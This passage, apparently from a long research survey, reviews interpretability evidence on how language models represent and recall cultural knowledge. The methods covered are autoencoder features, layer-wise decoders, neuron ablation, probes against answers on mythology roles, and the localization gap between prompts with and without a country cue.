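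The second explanation is absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some of the texts where both apply. Every text about Oran is also about Algeria, so ideally both an Algeria feature and an Oran feature would be active on it. If their directions have length 1 and the state contains one unit of each, the activity penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can instead merge the two directions into a single Oran feature and switch the Algeria feature off. If the directions are at right angles, the merged one has length √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours an Algeria feature that stays off for texts about Oran.

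*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated this with spelling. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word carried the information instead. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's spelling, but removing only the part of its direction unrelated to the letter S did not.

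They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Countries and cities form the same kind of hierarchy as letters and words. A researcher who looked only at the Algeria feature could conclude that the model does not connect Oran with Algeria, even though the Oran feature includes that connection. Absorption may well affect the comparison of 14 cultures, because Zou and colleagues chose the sparsest autoencoder available for each layer of Gemma-2-9B.

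Finally, several broad features can specify a place together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which would not need its own feature if the model had features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". This might also explain how steering succeeded for Thailand, whose profile combines many features across all layers. A probe can check for such combinations. If it can tell Oran from Constantine using the rebuilt state x̂, the dictionary distinguishes them, even if neither city has its own feature.

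### The dispute over what autoencoders find

Counting features this way assumes that they reflect something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They then used a language model to describe each feature and measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones.

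However, most features in the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens, at every layer, while features in the trained models' later layers depended less on particular tokens. An untrained network could therefore yield a convincing "Spain" feature, because "Spain" is a common token, but probably not one for Spanish table manners. So a long list of country-name features is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random copies.

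Other studies raise related doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of some autoencoders at random values. Probes that used five features from these did only 3 to 8% worse than probes on fully trained autoencoders. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If they do, some of the difference between forty Spanish features and three Algerian ones could depend on the random numbers that training starts from.

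However, Peng and colleagues' argument for using autoencoders for discovery applies here. A probe is better suited to testing whether a model separates Oran from Constantine, but an autoencoder is more useful for discovering that a model groups Mediterranean countries by olive oil or represents Russia mainly as a target of sanctions.

Researchers need to test a feature before naming it. Arif and colleagues found one at layer 34 of Qwen-3.5-27B that signalled that the model was about to depart from the prompt, whether or not the prompt was right. It could be mistaken for a detector of false cultural claims, because it was active on 60% of prompts containing a false claim about a country's customs but only 0.2% of prompts with no country or claim. However, when the prompt stated a true custom, the feature was active on 65% of the answers that went against that custom, compared with 17% of those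 that followed it.

To count features credibly for Spain and Algeria, researchers would need to compare towns that appear equally often in the autoencoder's training text, and repeat the comparison with several dictionary sizes and random starting points. If the Spanish towns still had more features, and there was no such gap in a copy of the model with random weights, the gap would probably come from what the model had learned.

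## Following a culture through the layers of a model

An autoencoder can show that a model has a feature for Algeria, but not when the model uses information about Algeria to answer a question. To find out, researchers follow a question from layer to layer. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) began such a study in *Entangled in Representations* and rewrote the paper in 2026 around a new method, CulTrace, which translates each layer's hidden states into words.

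### Turning hidden states into sentences

CulTrace uses a second language model, called a decoder, that takes hidden states as input and describes them in ordinary sentences. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study and then learns from LatentQA, a dataset that pairs hidden states with questions and answers about them. For example, a model is given a prompt that assigns it a persona, and the decoder has to name the persona from the hidden states alone. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers. The survey lists generalisation beyond such examples as an unsolved problem.

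Yu and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, 102 in all. They used them as follows:

1. The model reads a question about a country, then an instruction to think about the answer, give it in a single term and explain it.
2. The researchers save each layer's hidden states, but only for the tokens of the instruction.
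3. The decoder for that layer describes those states.
4. Another language model labels the description according to whether it mentions the topic, a culture or a specific answer. A culture can be the right one, a related one, an unrelated one or unspecified.

The second step is a safeguard, because a decoder that received the states for the question could read the question and answer it itself, without revealing anything about the model's progress.

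The researchers then scored how similar the decoded text was in meaning to the model's final answer. Text decoded from real hidden states scored higher than text decoded from random numbers. Text decoded from the whole prompt scored higher still, with the largest advantage in the early layers and the smallest in the middle-to-late ones. This would be expected if information about the question reaches the instruction gradually. The labels were also reliable. Two of the researchers labeled 100 descriptions by hand and agreed about the culture in 92, and the language model's labels matched theirs in 98.9% of those.

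These checks show that the decoded text depends on the hidden states. The text may still not reflect what the model has computed, because a decoder could extract a few clues from the states and generate the rest itself.

### When the right country appears

In all three models, the decoded text usually mentioned the topic first, then the right culture and finally an answer. Sometimes it mentioned another culture before the right one, as in an example about a South Korean snack where Japan appears before Korea. The labeling scheme counts Japan as a related culture for a question about Korea, but would count it as unrelated for a question about Ethiopia.

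Yu and colleagues used questions about everyday life that Myung and colleagues had collected. They recorded the first layer at which the right country appeared for each question, then averaged these layers over all the questions.

| Model | Number of layers | China | Spain | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 21.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 36 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| Gemma (4B) | 34 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 25.9 |

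On average, China first appeared 38 to 52% of the way through the models' layers, and Algeria 68 to 76%. The true delay for Algeria may be longer, because the average leaves out questions for which Algeria never appeared in the decoders' output.

A second measure checked whether the cultures named in the decoded text matched the correct one. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.531 for Spain and 0.069 for Algeria. The gap was smaller on a second set of questions, which Yu and colleagues made from the CANDLE collection. There, the model scored 0.561 for Spain and 0.292 for Nepal, the lowest of ten countries, which did not include Algeria.

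The everyday-life questions name the country, so the model does not have to guess that a question concerns Algeria. However, a decoder can detect Algeria in the states for the instruction only in the late layers. The model may be slow to carry information about the country forward from the question, or it may carry it forward in a form the decoder does not recognise.

A country may be readable from a model's hidden states halfway through the layers but not affect the answer until much later. Chelombitko and colleagues tested this in their 18 models by patching hidden states from prompts about one mythology into prompts about another. Patching in the first third of the layers rarely made the model prefer the first mythology's name. The effect peaked at a median depth of 89%, where patching changed the preference in about three-quarters of cases. Some of this late effect is unavoidable, because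 a state copied from near the end already contains most of the answer.

### Japan, the Maasai and the Inuit

Llama-3.1-8B's decoders typically mistook Algeria for North Africa or France. The first answer is too broad, since Algeria is in North Africa, and the second probably reflects colonial history and the amount of French text about the country. The other two models made some similar mistakes and others that are harder to explain.

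| Question about | Most frequent wrong cultures, Gemma (4B) | Most frequent wrong cultures, Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | US, Middle East, Maasai, Japan, Morocco | Inuit, Japan, France, North Africa, Morocco |
| Ethiopia | US, Maasai, Philippines, Japan, Middle East | Inuit, Japan, India, Maasai, US |
| South Korea | Japan, US, Maasai, Philippines, Ancient Egypt | Japan, Inuit, China, US, India |
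| Spain | US, Japan, Maasai, UK, Philippines | Inuit, Japan, France, US, Mexico |
| United States | Maasai, Japan, UK, Ancient Egypt, Mexico | Inuit, Japan, China, Western, Spain |

Japan is among the five most frequent errors for all ten countries in both models. The Maasai, a people of Kenya and Tanzania, are on all of Gemma's lists, and the Inuit are on all of Ministral's. When Ministral-8B's decoders output the Inuit for a question about Spanish sport, they are probably detecting that the question is about culture and filling in a stock example, not picking up a representation of the Inuit in the model.

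Japan may also be a stock example, which would make the Korean snack weaker evidence than it seems. But the models themselves may also be biased towards Japan. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found that models' answers lean towards Japan when the prompt names no country. As described earlier, Gemma-2-9B also has features that Japan shares with China, South Korea and Thailand.

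### Two countries that break the pattern

Accuracy on the everyday-life questions was fairly high for Ethiopia and low for the United States, even though the United States has far more training text, so accuracy doesn't simply follow the amount of text.

Ethiopia may be easier to identify because few other countries share its script, calendar and main dishes, so even a little text could be enough. Algeria shares its language, religion and much of its food with its neighbours, and the name search counts "North African" as wrong. Despite its good identification score, Ethiopia appeared late, at layer 21.4 on average in Ministral-8B and 22.7 in Gemma.

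The American result seems to depend on the questions. Llama-3.1-8B's highest score on the CANDLE set was for the United States, at 0.583. The United States was also one of the first two countries to appear in Ministral-8B and Gemma on either set. A plausible explanation is that American habits are the default in these models, so a description of school lunches or office hours doesn't mention America unless the topic is recognisably American, such as Thanksgiving. Ministral's frequent errors for the United States include "Western", which fits this explanation.

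### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested decoders trained on LatentQA, using Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They asked for facts such as a country's currency or the country a dish comes from, and compared the decoders, which had access to hidden states, with the same models given only the original text. For Llama, access to the hidden states did not improve accuracy. The decoder named the right currency 79% of the time and the text-only model 82%, and for dishes the figures were 45% and 58%.

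They then taught Llama-3.1-8B facts that its decoder had not been trained on, using biographies of invented people with names, countries and favourite foods. When the countries matched what the names suggested, the decoder identified them 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the people before training, this fell to 3%, so the decoder had evidently been guessing from the names. In a related experiment, a simple probe also did badly, so the shuffled facts may have been hard to read from those states by any method, but the decoder still gave answers when it had nothing to read.

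CulTrace's safeguard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the hidden states for the instruction are computed partly from the question before it. One of the paper's checks suggests that its decoders can behave as Li and colleagues describe. The decoders had to name the official currency of the United States from the hidden states of a phrase about it, and their accuracy varied by less than 0.03 from the first layer to the last. If they had been reporting facts the model had retrieved, their accuracy should have been clearly lower in the early layers.

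A decoder can also omit something the states contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word without saying it. In one comparison, a decoder trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Decoders trained on a model with the same secret word, where the concept was always present during training, recovered it only 35% of the time, although the word was still readable inside the decoder. A decoder could conceivably omit American culture for the same reason, since it is present in so much English text, but the high score on the CANDLE questions counts against a general blind spot.

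Decoded text can still help researchers find real problems in a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained decoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models without any labeled answers. Training rewarded each decoder for writing text from which a second network could rebuild the hidden state. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the decoded text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

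The same decoders also made false claims, such as naming a king who did not appear in a passage about his dynasty. The general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. So "North Africa" for Algeria is probably informative, while a decoder's single mention of Japan for a question about Korea may indicate only East Asia.

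The order of countries in CulTrace is more reliable than the layer numbers. Each decoder is a copy of the model it describes, so a poor score for Algeria indicates that some version of the model handles Algeria poorly, even if the fault is in the decoder. The score does not establish that Llama-3.1-8B recognises Algeria at layer 22.

### Why the earlier version reached another conclusion

The 2025 version of the paper concluded that cultures with little training text were less susceptible to bias. The 2026 version finds that models recognise these cultures in later layers and confuse them more. The two versions measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

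The earlier method, Culturescope, used activation patching rather than a trained decoder to draw out what a model associated with each country. It then measured flattening in hidden states as the share of a country's distinctive knowledge that seemed to come from another country. Yu and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters. Neighbouring countries tended to be sources for each other, and the United States, Iran and China were prominent sources for other countries. Assam and Indonesia had such low scores that the researchers left them off the diagram.

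They also gave the models multiple-choice questions with the right answer, an answer from another country in the same region and two random answers. The results for Llama-3.1 show how ignorance can look like fairness:

| Countries | Right answer | Neighbour's answer | Each random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 20% | 18% |
| Little training text | 37% | 19% | 21% |

For countries with little text, the model was wrong more often but no longer favoured the neighbour. A model that knows nothing about a country and guesses at random would appear unbiased on this test, so Yu and colleagues attributed the result to missing knowledge rather than fairness. The differences are only a few percentage points. When the tempting wrong answer came from a well-documented country instead of a neighbour, Llama-3.1 chose it slightly more often for countries with little text (21%) than for all countries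 (19%).

CulTrace measures whether the right culture appears and when, so a model scores worse if it doesn't know the culture. That makes it a better measure of separation, one of the three tests of granularity. The earlier version is still a useful warning that a low bias score can be a sign of coarse representation.

### Neurons that cultural answers depend on

A different approach is to switch off small parts of a model and see which answers suffer. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did this with neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Testing millions of them one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's contribution to the right answer as

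s = n × ∂P/∂n

where n is the neuron's value and ∂P/∂n is how quickly the probability P of the right answer changes with it. If a neuron has a value of 2 and the slope is 0.03, switching it off should lower the probability by about 0.06. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to zero.

They scored neurons on questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries and regions, subtracted each neuron's score on prompts that contained only the answer options, and kept the neurons that scored highest. They then discarded neurons that only track country names, which they found using short passages. In one passage, a man applies for internships in two countries and hears back from one. Answering where he went requires following the country's name but no knowledge of either country. The feature studies in the previous section mostly lacked this control.

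The remaining neurons, which Yamamoto and colleagues call culture-general, made up less than 1% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on new topics, such as family and holidays, by 21 to 30 percentage points.

| Model | Everyday culture, before and after | Common sense, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 79.7 → 75.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 80.9 → 79.3 |
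| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 81.8 → 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 76.7 → 52.0 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 80.4 → 70.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 79.7 → 71.9 |

Guessing would give 25% on the cultural questions. Switching off the same number of random neurons usually lowered scores by a point or two. In most of the models, switching off the selected neurons mainly damaged cultural knowledge, but Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly as much common sense. Its selected neurons seem to support recall in general.

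Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. Switching off Mexico's neurons hurt answers about Mexico most, and on average Spain was the next most affected of the 16. The top neuron for Iran also contributed to answers about Azerbaijan. This is good causal evidence that models use some of the same parts for related cultures. It does not show that the model can't tell those cultures apart, because a shared neuron may represent something they really have in common.

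Each neuron helped on only some of the questions about a country. The top neuron for Iran helped on 38% of the Iranian questions, and the top culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12B helped on 29% of all questions. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that these neurons hold pieces of cultural knowledge rather than controlling all of it. None of the eight countries is in Africa, so the study can't show whether a model holds fewer such pieces for Algeria than for Spain.

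Most of the neurons were in the early and middle layers. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) had placed them mainly in the upper layers, by looking for neurons active on text about few cultures and not tied to one language. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce that result on Gemma-3-12B, and switching off the neurons they found with that method hardly changed the model's answers. They suggest that the method picks out neurons that respond to characteristic words. If the useful neurons do come early, they could supply knowledge of a country well before a decoder can read its name or the model settles on an answer.

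### Language, country and the two Koreas

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, asked whether a model handles a question about Spain the same way in English and Spanish. They took 50 questions about everyday life, adapted them to seven countries and translated each version into the language of every country. They treated British and American English, the Spanish of Spain and Mexico, and the Korean of North and South Korea as separate languages.

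For each question, they traced which features in Gemma-2-2B influenced which others on the way to the answer. The result is a network of weighted links, and the overlap between two networks is

J = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of link i in each. If two networks share a link of weight 0.6 and each also has a link of weight 0.4 that the other lacks, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

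Questions about the same country overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.03 between English and Spanish, while questions in American English about different countries overlapped by 0.15 to 0.56. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model's path depends more on the language of a question than on the country. The two Koreas stood out, with questions about them overlapping by 0.44 in American English and 0.57 in the Spanish of Spain, but by only 0.10 in South Korean and 0.04 in North Korean. Cho and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

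The length of the countries' names may explain much of this. In American English, the scores fall into two groups. South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK, whose names take at least two words in a sentence, overlapped by 0.30 or more. Spain, Mexico and China, whose names take one word, overlapped by 0.43 or more. Pairs across the two groups overlapped by at most 0.19. Spain appears much closer to China (0.43) than to the UK (0.19), which makes little sense as a comparison of cultures. A longer name shifts every later word by a place, which could break the match between two otherwise similar networks.

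The Korean results have the same pattern. In South Korean, North Korea grouped with the US, the UK and China, whose usual names all have two syllables, while South Korea grouped with Spain and Mexico. The gap between the Koreas may come from the length of their names rather than anything the model has learned about their politics. Translation also changes the number and order of words, so the low overlap between languages could be partly an artefact too. Repeating the test with names of equal length would settle this for countries, but languages are harder to match.

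### Looking below the country

All of these experiments treat the country as the smallest unit, so none of them tests how much detail models represent within a country. They provide evidence about whether models distinguish one country from another, and the neuron study also shows that models use the neurons it identified.

The neuron method would be the easiest to extend, because it needs only questions with known answers and does not depend on a decoder's vocabulary. Researchers could use the questions about Indian states in *SANSKRITI* to find the neurons that matter for answers about Kerala, then switch them off and see whether accuracy falls as much for neighbouring Tamil Nadu as for Kerala. If it does, they could then check whether the questions concern customs that the two states share.

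## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model does not express

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to express it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by checking whether a probe can identify the culture from the model's hidden state and whether the model answers correctly. Switching off neurons can show what a right answer depends on, but not which of these causes explains a wrong one.

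| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Culture readable in the hidden state | Known and expressed | Recognised but not produced |
| Culture not readable | A guess, or knowledge the probe missed | Probably missing |

The two kinds of wrong answer call for different remedies. More training text or a search tool can supply a missing fact, while a better prompt or training in how to answer is more likely to bring out a fact the model already holds. Right answers in the bottom row also need care, because a model that guessed correctly may answer wrongly when the question is reworded.

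### Twenty-seven roles in ten mythologies

Chelombitko and colleagues filled in this table for mythology, where folklorists have long recorded which figures play the same part in different traditions. They took 27 roles from the Thompson Motif-Index, a standard catalogue of folk narrative, and listed who or what fills each one in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. For four of the 270 entries, the tradition has no real counterpart (Japanese mythology has no flood survivor, for example), so they excluded these from scoring.

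They applied four methods to 18 open-weight models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. The first two were the probe and the activation patching described earlier. The third was a logit lens, which applies the model's readout to earlier layers, and they used it to track when the right name emerged. For the fourth, they asked the models to supply the names themselves. Each question had five wordings, and a model passed if it got at least three right.

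The researchers added a multiple-choice test as a check. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

In every model, most entries were recognised but not produced (51 to 76%, with an average of 65%). Another 10 to 33%, or 18% on average, were neither recognised nor produced. Larger models in a family had a smaller gap between probe results and answers, but the gap did not disappear in any family.

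The cell shares imply that the models answered 17% of questions correctly, but the accuracy figures give 26%, so the shares probably come from a different round of scoring. The main result still holds on average, because if 79% of names are readable and 26% of answers are right, at least 53% of entries must be readable but wrong. For Gemma-4-31B, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 26%, so the claim about every model is less secure.

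Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish the traditions early and lose the distinction when they turn hidden states into words. With the logit lens, the right name did not rank first for even 5% of entries until the last 12% of layers, and patching also worked best in late layers, as described earlier. The logit lens result is weak evidence for this conclusion because training fits the readout to the final layer's states, so the lens may miss a name that earlier layers encode in another form.

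### One name through the table

Ilmarinen is the smith of the gods in Finnish mythology. To test the hidden state, the researchers give a model a sentence saying that he is the smith of the gods, without mentioning Finland, and average the states over the tokens of his name. A probe trained on other entries then predicts which of the ten traditions he belongs to. To test the model's answer, they ask it who the smith of the gods is in Finnish mythology.

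If the probe picks Finnish and the model answers "Ilmarinen", the entry goes in the top left cell. If the probe picks Finnish but the model answers "Väinämöinen", a sage from the same epic, the entry counts as recognised but not produced. If the probe picks Japanese, the same wrong answer counts as missing knowledge.

These outcomes are invented, but the answer "Väinämöinen" shows a weakness in the diagnosis. The answer still comes from Finnish mythology, so the model has not lost the culture that the probe detected. It has confused two Finnish figures, and the probe did not test whether the model's internal states distinguish them.

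Chelombitko and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to be refusals, hedges or plausible figures from the right tradition. When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so it was not settling on Zeus or any other stock answer. This fits poorly with the paper's description of the failure as a collapse onto the dominant traditions.

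### What the probe leaves untested

Telling ten traditions apart requires only coarse distinctions. A model could distinguish Finnish mythology from Chinese, since they have little in common, without being able to distinguish Finnish from Estonian. In the terms used earlier, the probe tests separation, while naming the smith also requires inner detail.

Spelling alone can also often identify a name's culture. The Finnish entries include Väinämöinen, Lemminkäinen and Joukahainen, so a classifier can guess from the ending that Ilmarinen is Finnish. The probes beat the spelling classifier's 60%, reported earlier, by an average of 19 points, and the difference was statistically reliable for 17 of the 18 models. That margin is more informative than the probes' raw score, particularly because some names fill several roles. Väinämöinen fills three, so the probes and the spelling classifier could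 both have been trained on the name in one role and tested on it in another.

The comparison is also uneven because only the model has to get from the role to the name. Calderon and colleagues found that this direction can be harder even for facts a model has stored. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the original text, but 74% of those that reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when the model could choose from a list. An encyclopaedia is more likely to introduce Ilmarinen and then call him a smith than the reverse, so part of the gap in mythology may come from a general difficulty with reversed questions.

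*Inside-Out* makes a fairer comparison because both of its measures had the candidate answers available. It pairs correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and defines a model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. It calculates this share once from the model's internal computations and once from its outputs. Across three open-weight models, the internal measure was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms. This is good evidence that models hold facts they do not express, though the study covered general facts rather than cultural ones.

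### What the multiple-choice test adds

Chelombitko and colleagues designed their multiple-choice test to match the probe's task. For each role, a model saw the ten names that fill it, one per tradition, and had to choose the one from a given tradition. Average accuracy on the test was 12 points below the probe's and 41 points above that of free answers. The test therefore addresses the objection that picking from ten options is easier than producing a name.

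It does not answer the other objections. All ten options are smiths, so a model only needs to recognise which name is Finnish, and the spelling of "Ilmarinen" again helps with that. It could choose correctly without knowing that Ilmarinen is a smith. A harder version would list ten Finnish figures and ask which one is the smith. A model that passed this harder test but could not name Ilmarinen unaided would have knowledge that it failed to recall.

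The probe can miss information that a model uses. Gemma-4-31B chose the right name 95% of the time, but the probe identified the tradition in only 69% of cases. Some entries in the "probably missing" cell are therefore likely to be in the wrong place. Llama-3.2-1B scored low because it rarely responded with a letter.

The test also gave the clearest sign of flattening in answers. On questions about Roman mythology, 49% of wrong choices were the Greek figure in the same role, compared with about 11% if errors were random. The 49% may be too high because five roles have the same Greek and Roman name, such as Apollo for the sun god. A model that picked the "Greek" Apollo would have been marked wrong despite giving the right name.

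These models can usually tell ten famous mythologies apart but seldom recall who fills a given role. There is no proof that they store the specific answer and suppress it.

### The explicit-implicit gap

A researcher can also look for unexpressed knowledge without a probe, by asking the same question with and without a cultural cue. GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, answered "orange". Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call the resulting difference in performance the explicit-implicit localization gap:

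gap = P(y | c + q) − P(y′ | q′)

Here q is a question in English, c is a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and y is the answer that fits Turkey. q′ and y′ are the same question and answer in Turkish, without the statement. If a model gives the answer that fits Turkey with probability 0.90 when asked in English with the statement and 0.55 when asked in Turkish without it, the gap is 0.35, or 35 percentage points.

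They tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The models were GPT-4o and open-weight models from the Aya, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had two options, one American and one local. The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for Aya-8B in Bengali, even though Aya was designed to be multilingual. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points to 22 between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and from 37 to 20 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap.

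The formula changes both the language of the question and the presence of the cue. A model that reads Bengali badly will have a large gap even if the missing cue makes no difference. To isolate the cue's effect, researchers should compare Bengali prompts with and without it.

The size of the gap also depends on what the questions ask. On questions about cities, Gemma-2-9B chose the local option 43% of the time when the prompt didn't name a country and 100% of the time when it did. But if the options are an American and a Turkish city, "I live in Turkey" almost reveals the answer. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about cultural facts, naming the country raised the model's score only from 75% to 86%. That 11-point increase is probably a better estimate of how much cultural knowledge the model had but did not express.

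Some of the remaining gap exists because some questions have no clear answer unless the country is known. There was a gap even for the United States, where stating that the user lived there raised the share of American answers to English prompts from 60% to 90%. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of city questions and 32% of name questions that gave no context, which is reasonable when the user could be anywhere.

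### One direction for several languages

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the layers where Gemma-2-9B uses the cue. They copied the last token's hidden state from a prompt that stated the country into one that did not. The options had letters in the first prompt and numbers in the second, so a copied state that already held the answer would make the model reply with a letter. When the state came from between about layers 23 and 30 of 42, the model instead became more likely to reply with the number of the local option, so the state evidently carried the culture but not yet the answer. The same layers mattered when only the language hinted at the culture, though the effect was weaker.

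To steer the model, they averaged its internal state over prompts that stated the country and over prompts that didn't, subtracted the second average from the first, and added the difference while the model answered. A difference calculated from English prompts also worked in the other languages. They then averaged the differences for all but one culture and used the result to steer answers for the culture left out. Local answers rose from 56% to 68% for Turkey, 55% to 69% for Russia and 60% to 64% for France, compared with 86% to 91% when the prompt stated the country.

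Two results suggest that such a direction does more than steer the model away from the one American option in every question. The direction built from the other four cultures also raised the share of American answers for the United States, from 60 to 66%, and the researchers saw a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture.

However, steering did little for factual knowledge. On CulturalBench, the two main versions raised accuracy from 75% to 77% and 78%. The direction seems to make the model favour the local option more than it helps the model retrieve facts, which is consistent with the uneven country-by-country results described earlier.

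Stating the country also made stories more similar and more stereotyped, which steering largely avoided. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Veselovsky and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between local accuracy and diversity.

### Evidence that some knowledge is missing

Better prompts cannot recover what a model never learned. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 short factual questions that native speakers had written from local sources in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68% correctly, GPT-5.5 answered 55%, and the other models answered about half or fewer. On questions where a model's knowledge was weak, even the best of 32 attempts scored low.

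Translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5%. It should have helped much more if these models knew the answers and merely struggled with Thai or Korean. The score was 25.9% with web search and 25.8% with both translation and search. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so many of the facts may have been rare or absent in the English part of the training data.

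The questions may over-represent what models don't know, because the researchers reviewed any that three leading models answered easily, and could revise or replace them. Models may also know answers that they repeatedly fail to give, as *Inside-Out* found with some answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. Caution may explain one of the lowest scores in *MSQA*. On a measure that combines accuracy with willingness to answer, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, compared with 43.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model probably didn't lose that much knowledge, but across all languages it avoided answering 39% of the time, up from 18% for the older model.

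*WikiOriginQA* (2026) provides more ambiguous evidence. Its questions come from different language editions of Wikipedia. Models scored low on questions from every edition, but did better when the subject also had an article in English. Models may learn such facts from English text. But subjects with English articles are also more famous, so they appear more often in text in other languages too.

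Smaller models are more likely to be missing the knowledge altogether. Calderon and colleagues estimated that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, while the 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23%. In Gemini 3 Pro, obscurity mainly affected recall. The model had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Missing knowledge is therefore a more serious possibility in the small open-weight models that researchers can probe than in the large closed models that most people use.

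Reasoning before answering helps to separate missing knowledge from knowledge the model does not express. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored.

### Whether English-centred processing explains the gap

A model might also fail in other languages because it processes them through English. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies of this, including work by Wendler and colleagues (2024), in which Llama-2's middle layers relied on English representations even when the prompt and answer were in another language. A Japanese question about pumpkins would then activate much the same concept as an English one, including the colour orange. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) suggests that such processing may partly explain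 why models score better in English.

Researchers disagree about whether the shared representation is English. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that it can lean towards other languages that are common in the training data, and Veselovsky and colleagues cite work that treats it as neutral between languages. A steering direction that transfers from English to Turkish is consistent with either account.

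Chelombitko and colleagues asked their mythology questions in English and in a modern language associated with each tradition. Scores averaged 23% in English and 19% in the other languages, and English's lead was largest for Greek mythology (24 points) and Egyptian (18). Scores on the Finnish and Chinese questions were 6 and 7 points higher than on their English versions. These differences are small, since scores on two sets of English questions about Mesopotamia differed by 4 points.

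Models also got different names right in the two languages, which is a stronger result. Whether a model got a name right correlated at 0.57 between wordings in the same language, but only 0.29 between languages. If a model simply translated each question into English before answering, the correlation between languages should be higher, although translation errors would also lower it. Counting a name as known if the model got it right in either language raised the average from 26% to 34%. A user would not get all of that gain, because they would not always know which of the two answers was right.

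Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions concerned local culture and others were general. They modelled the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

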